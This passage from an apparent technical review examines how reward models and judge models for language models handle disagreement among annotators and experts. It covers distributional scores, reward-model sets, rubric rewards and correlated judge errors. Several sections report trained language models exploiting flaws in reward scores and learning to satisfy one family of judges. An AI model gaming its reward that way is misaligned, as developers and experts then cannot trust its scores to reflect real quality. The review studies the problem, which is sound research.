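The distributions are more useful for deciding which comparisons to send to a person. On one test of helpfulness, the model chose the better of two responses 80.8% of the time. When it left out the 30% of comparisons with the most overlap between the two sets of scores, it chose correctly on 88.1% of the rest. An ordinary reward model could also leave out pairs with similar scores, and the main tests did not compare the two approaches.

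### Sets of reward models

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models, each with a weight, and each model still gives one score per response. They call a set of models calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For the panel that disagreed about reminders, two models are enough, one with weight 0.6 that ranks A over B over C and one with weight 0.4 that ranks B over C over A.

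Halpern and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the two shares. The two-model set has an error of 0. A single model that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.107, because it is off by 40 percentage points on two of the three pairs. They also show that small annotator panels increase the measured error by the same amount on average for every set, so panel size doesn't change which set is best on average.

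In theory, halving the permitted error only doubles the number of models needed. Finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally infeasible even for a single prompt, so the team trained the models one at a time, each on the error left by those before it. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had lower errors than any single model that gives a definite verdict on each pair. This is a weak test, because a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts probabilities, can also do better than such a model. The Bradley–Terry model's error for the panel on reminders is 0.031.

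The models in a set don't correspond to real groups of experts. Calibrated sets for Panels X and Y could be identical and could misstate how many experts would rank B first. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with the population unusually often and still keep the set fairly well calibrated. Removing these models gives some protection against extreme views, but it could also remove the view of a few specialists who are right.

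### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

All these methods start with annotators choosing between two responses, and an annotator has to pick a winner even if both are acceptable to them. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Malaysian participants judge each response separately instead. One example was the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia itself, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so either date is defensible.

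For each of 107 prompts, three of the 20 participants marked each of three AI-written responses as acceptable or not. Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more participants. For these prompts, a system that keeps only the most accepted response would discard another that most participants found acceptable.

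The 79% is weaker evidence of shared views than the title suggests. Participants accepted 65% of responses. If they had accepted them at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study also reports that one response position won far more often than the others under the single-winner rule. But 41% of prompts had no unique winner, so the way the team broke ties may explain much of that position's lead.

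The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which forced choices would hide. But no group made forced choices on the same prompts, so the study can't show how a reward model trained on those choices would differ. The participants were also members of the public judging social questions, and doctors might accept fewer answers to a question about a drug dose.

Asking an expert panel which replies are acceptable could change the outcome, because the same pairwise votes can come from two different situations. If the majority, who dislike reminders, would accept A and B, and the experts who insist on reminders would accept B and C, everyone would accept B. If the majority would accept only A, no reply satisfies the whole panel, and somebody has to decide whether reminders are required.

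### Acting on a known spread

If the developer knows how experts' scores for each response are spread, the simplest policy is to train the language model to maximise the mean score. This works well if the scores differ because of slips or experts' changing moods. If they differ because experts apply different standards, the mean is a compromise that may not match any expert's score.

Shirali and colleagues give an argument for averaging anyway. Adding 5 points to all of one expert's scores would not change her votes, which depend only on the gaps between scores. It would also leave the ranking by mean score unchanged, but it could change which response is best for the least satisfied expert. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages are unaffected by such shifts. The proof doesn't determine the weights, and they describe the choice of aggregation as "inherently a social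 and policy question".

A cautious developer subtracts some multiple of the spread from the mean. If A has a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 1.5, and B has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5, subtracting the spread once leaves 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. This makes sense when a high spread signals danger, but it also penalises answers that are hard to judge and correct answers that only specialists recognise as correct.

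Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without labels showing which criterion each had used. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. A model that predicted a distribution of scores did so in 32.1% of pairs when the team used the mean, but in only 13.4% when they used a value near the bottom of the distribution. With that low value, its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from using a cautious score, not from predicting a distribution alone. Recording which criterion each annotator had used would have addressed the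 problem more directly.

The developer can also train several language models. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes looking for Pareto-optimal models. A model is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would suit one group better without suiting another worse. For the panel on reminders, this criterion rules out C, since everyone prefers B to it, but doesn't settle the choice between A and B.

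Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use several models. A system can show the user answers from all of them, let the user choose one, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random choice may suit story-writing, but in medicine the advice a patient gets would depend on luck. Showing the answers side by side would suit a doctor who has time to compare them.

Other methods fit the reward to one person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden description of the user and conditions both the reward model and the language model on it. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model question each of 30 people about their reasons and suggest features they might have overlooked. They then gave the conversation to a judge model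 as instructions, and it predicted that person's verdicts 9% to 12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. The tasks were simple games and dilemmas about self-driving cars. A similar conversation with an expert could reveal whether she objects to a missing reminder or to something else.

### Evidence from trained language models

A reward model that fits the votes better doesn't necessarily produce a better language model, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including responses that exploit flaws in the scores. Only some of the studies went on to train a language model.

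| Study | Use of the scores | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Choosing between existing responses | Fewer harmful choices with cautious scores | Known safe and harmful responses |
| Halpern and colleagues | Ranking 100 responses per prompt | The models in a set ranked responses differently | No quality test |
| Shirali and colleagues | Training a language model directly on votes | Agreement with average preferences rose from 67.4% to 71.7% | Three simulated types of user |
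| Fang and colleagues | Training a language model and selecting responses | Higher scores with anchors | Another reward model |
| Wang and colleagues | Training a language model | 74.8 on MT-Bench, against 73.6 and 71.5 with ordinary reward models | A judge model |

The gains in Shirali and colleagues' experiment depend on a procedure that is unrealistic because real experts would remember their earlier answers. The simulated users preferred long, short or medium-length texts, and the team sampled their votes on each pair repeatedly until all three agreed.

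Some of the most relevant evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, and it suggests that the simple change of keeping vote shares may help even when the reward model still has one score per response. When they trained a language model with reward models fitted to majority labels, it soon began exploiting flaws in the scores, and its quality fell. The same happened with reward models that had a spread but no anchors. They do not report the same rapid decline for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to vote shares. The anchored models did best, and cautious scores selected better responses than mean scores did. But all these tests were judged by a reward model with a single score, so they cannot show whether experts on both sides of a dispute would be more satisfied.

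Wang and colleagues found an improvement of 1.2 points over the better of two ordinary reward models. Their standard reward is the mean of the sampled scores, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the rest of the distribution. When they subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean to take the spread into account in choosing among existing responses, accuracy rose by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points.

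None of these experiments asked a divided panel of experts to judge the trained model. A direct test would start with experts whose standards are on record, such as clinicians who do and don't require AI reminders. The developer would train language models from the same votes using an ordinary score, a mean, a cautious score and a set of reward models. New experts from both camps would then judge the answers without knowing which method produced them, marking each as acceptable or not and giving a reason. Reporting each camp's results separately would show whether a method produced answers both camps could accept or just moved the dissatisfaction from one camp to the other.

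## Rewards built from rubrics and named attributes

Developers can build the reward from smaller judgements, such as whether an answer names the right drug and whether it gives the dose, instead of from overall preference votes. They can then see which judgement the experts dispute and work out how much it matters.

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, give the usual formula for a rubric:

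reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Each verdict is 1 (met), 0 (not met), or the average of several such judgments. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so it subtracts points when met and doesn't raise the maximum score.

### When a disputed criterion changes the ranking

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. Experts agree about everything except whether response A meets the second criterion, and they split evenly on that.

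| Response | First (5 points) | Second (3 points) | Third (2 points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, according to half the experts | Met | Met | Met | 10 |
| A, according to the other half | Met | Not met | Met | 7 |
| B, according to everyone | Met | Met | Not met | 8 |

Averaging the verdicts gives A 8.5 points, so training would favour A, although half the experts would prefer B. A reward model trained on the experts' votes would instead score the two responses equally. A has the higher average because its supporters put it 2 points ahead, while B's supporters put B only 1 point ahead. Using the average is reasonable only if the points measure how much each criterion matters to both groups.

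Averaging can even produce a result that most of the experts disagree with. If only 40% of them think A meets the second criterion, A's average score is 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 8.2, which is still higher than B's, although 60% of the experts prefer B.

Many disputes can't change a ranking at all, and a developer can find out by calculating the gap between the two scores:

1. Ignore every undisputed criterion on which both responses got the same verdict, because it adds the same amount to both.
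2. Add up the gap from the other undisputed criteria.
3. Settle every disputed verdict in A's favour, then every one in B's favour, and see whether the same response wins both times.

In the example, the third criterion puts A ahead by 2 points. A keeps that lead if it meets the second criterion, but falls 1 point behind if it misses those 3 points, so the experts' dispute determines whether A wins. If the second criterion were worth only 1 point, A would lead by either 2 points or 1 and would win whichever experts were right.

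Like the interval arithmetic for concepts, this test can include combinations of verdicts that no expert holds. Suppose responses A and B both imply the required point without stating it. Lenient experts pass both, giving A 10 and B 8, while strict experts fail both, giving A 7 and B 5. Every expert puts A ahead by 2 points, but if the two verdicts are settled separately, A could fail while B passes, and B would win 8 to 7. Scoring both responses using one expert's verdicts at a time avoids this false alarm.

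Experts can also agree on every verdict and still rank the responses differently because they weight the criteria differently, and more careful labelling can't settle that dispute. If everyone thinks A fails the second criterion, B wins by a point, but an expert who would swap the weights of the second and third criteria would put A ahead by a point.

Some training methods can give a narrow lead as much weight as a wide one. In GRPO, a common method, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. It also divides each response's distance from the average by the spread of the group's scores, so if a group contained only A and B, A's half-point lead would count as much as a three-point lead. The studies below use groups of 8 or 16, which weakens this effect, but a disputed criterion can still have a large influence when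 the responses are otherwise similar.

### Deciding which attribute labels to buy

The attribute-based reward model that Laguna and colleagues proposed in July 2025 rates ten attributes, including honesty, safety and verbosity, and computes

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

The c's are the predicted ratings, each with a mean and a variance. The model sets the weights, w, separately for each prompt, so safety can count more for a question about medicines than for a request for a poem. A dispute about safety would then matter more for the question about medicines.

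Labelling ten attributes for every pair of responses is expensive, so the method buys labels one at a time. Each label records which of two responses is better on one attribute. To choose the next one, the method compares the predictions of several plausible versions of the model:

expected information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that the first response is more honest, and another gives 10%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69, while each version's prediction has an entropy of 0.33. The expected gain is 0.37, because a label should help show which version is right. If both versions predict 50%, the gain is zero. The paper's formula has the two entropies in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since every gain would then be zero or negative.

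In principle, then, the method can avoid paying for labels on disputed attributes. If the model has learned that experts split evenly on a certain kind of pair, all its versions will predict 50%. But it has to learn this from experts who disagree, and until then a dispute can look like a gap in its knowledge. Suppose experts are split evenly on the pair above. The first expert chooses the first response, and the model's prediction rises from 50% to 82%. The second chooses the other response, and the prediction falls back to 50%. The developer has paid for two labels, and the formula still gives an expected gain of 0.37 for a third. More labels will not settle the matter, because neither version predicts an even split.

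Laguna and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem because a single judge model based on GPT-4o supplied all the attribute labels. Choosing labels by expected gain improved the attribute predictions fastest, but accuracy on overall preferences was about the same for every strategy. With human experts, the developer could send some of the chosen pairs to two people. If they often disagree, asking them how they define honesty would be better than collecting another label.

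### Judge models that disagree with themselves

Yin and colleagues filter out criteria that a judge model scores inconsistently. The judge marks each of 16 responses five times on every criterion. If its verdicts on the same response vary too much compared with the differences between responses, they leave that criterion out of the reward for that prompt. Across five test sets, this raised a small language model's average score from 30.6 to 33.7. Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered the average.

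The filter deals with occasion noise, but it keeps any criterion that the judge misreads the same way every time. Yin and colleagues also tried making the judge always choose its most probable output, which can make verdicts more repeatable, but the judge's agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

The paper reports that its filtered verdicts match experts' labels more than 95% of the time, but filtering can't explain the figure. On legal and financial tasks, one judge's unfiltered verdicts were wrong on 27.8% of items. The filter dropped about 15% of items, so even if the judge had been wrong on every dropped item, nearly 13% of items would still have been wrong, but the paper reports 1.8%. Either the judge's verdicts or the experts' labels must have changed between the two comparisons. The experts' labels for the same items also varied with the judge under test, so the experts may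 not have worked independently of the judges.

### Using disagreement between judge models in training

Judge models also disagree with each other, and *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement as a training signal. In its experiments, each judge reads the whole rubric and gives a response one overall rating. If two judges differ by more than a set share of the scale, usually 30%, the method replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group, so the response has no influence on training. The table shows the HealthBench scores of language models trained with different rewards.

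| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| The same, without disputed responses | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, without disputed responses | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges' scores did not beat using the better judge alone, but leaving out the responses they disagreed on did. It is less certain how much of the gain comes from this filter. In a test on 1,000 prompts, leaving out 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but leaving out 2% lowered it to 0.273. Removing so few responses should hardly matter, so chance variation between training runs probably explains some of these differences. On science questions, where Liu and colleagues repeated the training five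 times, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues also examined why judges disagreed. One rubric required a response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. In another case, a response gave the right hormone but left out a required term, and the ratings were 4.00 and 2.63. The criteria were explicit in both cases, so they attribute the disagreement to differences in the judges' strictness rather than to ambiguity. In four training runs with these two judges, the filter removed 25% of the responses, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those.

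Such a one-sided pattern suggests level noise, a difference in how strict the judges are overall, which is a poor reason to discard a response. If one judge rated every response 1.5 points higher than the other, the two would rank all the responses identically, yet the filter would remove every one. Subtracting each judge's average rating first would avoid this. But strictness doesn't explain every disagreement, because a nearly perfect rating for a response that contradicts an essential criterion is a mistake.

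Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could also remove cases where only one judge notices a safety problem. Using it with human experts creates another problem. If clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, discarding every disputed response leaves the chatbot with no training on the matter, so it will probably keep doing whatever it did before.

### Criteria that several models propose

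Disagreement can begin earlier, when somebody decides which criteria belong in the rubric. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three language models from different companies each write 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question. A fourth model removed faulty criteria and grouped those with the same meaning. The team kept a criterion only if all three models had written a version of it.

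For each of 17 questions, two medical experts then rated criteria from two lists, one produced by this process and one by a single model, without knowing the source of either list.

| Share of criteria rated | Expert A: single model | Expert A: consensus | Expert B: single model | Expert B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant | 86.8% | 99.3% | 86.0% | 99.3% |
| Medically valid | 98.5% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
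| Limited to one requirement | 88.2% | 83.1% | 89.0% | 86.0% |
| Distinct from the others | 97.8% | 95.6% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| Good in all four respects | 76.5% | 79.4% | 72.8% | 78.7% |

The gain in clinical relevance is large, but the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. The fourth model also screened and rewrote the consensus criteria, so the gain may not come from agreement alone.

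Expert A judged 19 of the 272 criteria irrelevant and Expert B judged 20, but they often disagreed about which ones. Their raw agreement was 93%, which means that they agreed on only 10 irrelevant criteria. Kappa for relevance was 0.475.

The ratings also don't show whether the consensus lists left out anything important, because the experts judged only the criteria they were given. A specialist's most valuable contribution may be a criterion that none of the models would propose. Requiring unanimity also makes omissions likely. If each model independently has a 70% chance of proposing a useful criterion, all three will propose it only 34% of the time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge both this loss and the risk that the models share an error.

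Language models trained with the consensus criteria scored 32.7 on HealthBench's hard questions, compared with 26.0 for the best of three trained with a single model's criteria. The score rose to 36.4 when the judge also gave 0 points for missing information and −1 for wrong information. Experts might find that distinction useful too, since an answer that omits a warning needs a different correction from one that gives a false warning. Each result comes from a single training run.

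### Legal preferences that rarely reversed

Preferences built from attributes can seem very stable when other judge models check them. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question using retrieved passages, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. A judge model labelled the responses, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. If the passages contained the answer, the rule compared two responses on these attributes in order and stopped at the first difference:

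1. whether the response attempts an answer
2. whether the passages support it
3. whether it is legally correct
4. whether it is complete

If the passages did not contain the answer, the rule simply preferred a response that declined to answer.

This produced 1,220 preference pairs. When the team rebuilt them from the labels of three other judge models, 91.7% kept the same winner, only 15 (1.2%) reversed, and the other 86 no longer had a clear winner.

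Most of the pairs were easy, however. In 957 of them, one response attempted an answer and the other declined, and the judges agreed almost perfectly on which was which. By the paper's figures, the preference kept its direction in 99.8% of those pairs, but in only about 164 (62%) of the other 263. More than a third of the preferences that depended on support, correctness or completeness disappeared or reversed. The judges agreed least on whether the passages supported a response, with a kappa of 0.38, although the lopsided labels lowered that figure.

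The 1.2% also doesn't test the rule, because the team applied the same order of attributes to every judge's labels. A lawyer might put legal correctness before support from the passages and prefer a correct answer with one unsupported detail to a well-supported answer that gets the law wrong. The lawyer would then reverse the preference even if all four judges agreed on every label. Franzone and colleagues state that agreement among judge models does not replace validation by legal experts.

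### Why judge models cannot stand in for a panel of experts

Judge models often make the same mistakes, as they did on the computer tasks in *OSReward*. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges such a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right about 92% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The formula describes the precision of an average, not how often a majority vote is right, but a developer who counts three matching verdicts as three separate opinions will still be far too confident.

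Judge models can also share a standard that people don't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human raters on seven datasets that mostly used graded criteria. On all seven, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels. The judges were given reworded rubrics, so some of their apparent errors may have come from reading the criteria differently. An overseer who saw only the judges' verdicts could not tell whether the judges had made the same mistake or had interpreted the criteria the same way.

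Even a judge that matches human ratings may match only one group of people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. The same judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Each group was fairly consistent, but the two seem to have been rating different things. A hospital that wants its judge model to reflect emergency physicians' standards therefore has to compare the model's scores with emergency physicians' ratings.

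Training can reduce judges' agreement about whether responses meet a rubric's criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used two judge models to apply physicians' criteria to responses from before and after rubric training. The judge from the same family as the one used in training marked criteria as met that the other rejected in 27.5% of cases before training and in 44% to 46% afterwards. The trained model had probably learned to write responses that satisfied that family of judges in particular, which a check of only the original model's responses would have missed.

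Experts can disagree about a criterion even when every judge model applies it the same way. For example, half of a panel may accept an implied warning while the other half requires an explicit one. If the judges have all learned to accept implied warnings, their agreement would hide the dispute. To find such disputes, experts also need to label a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.
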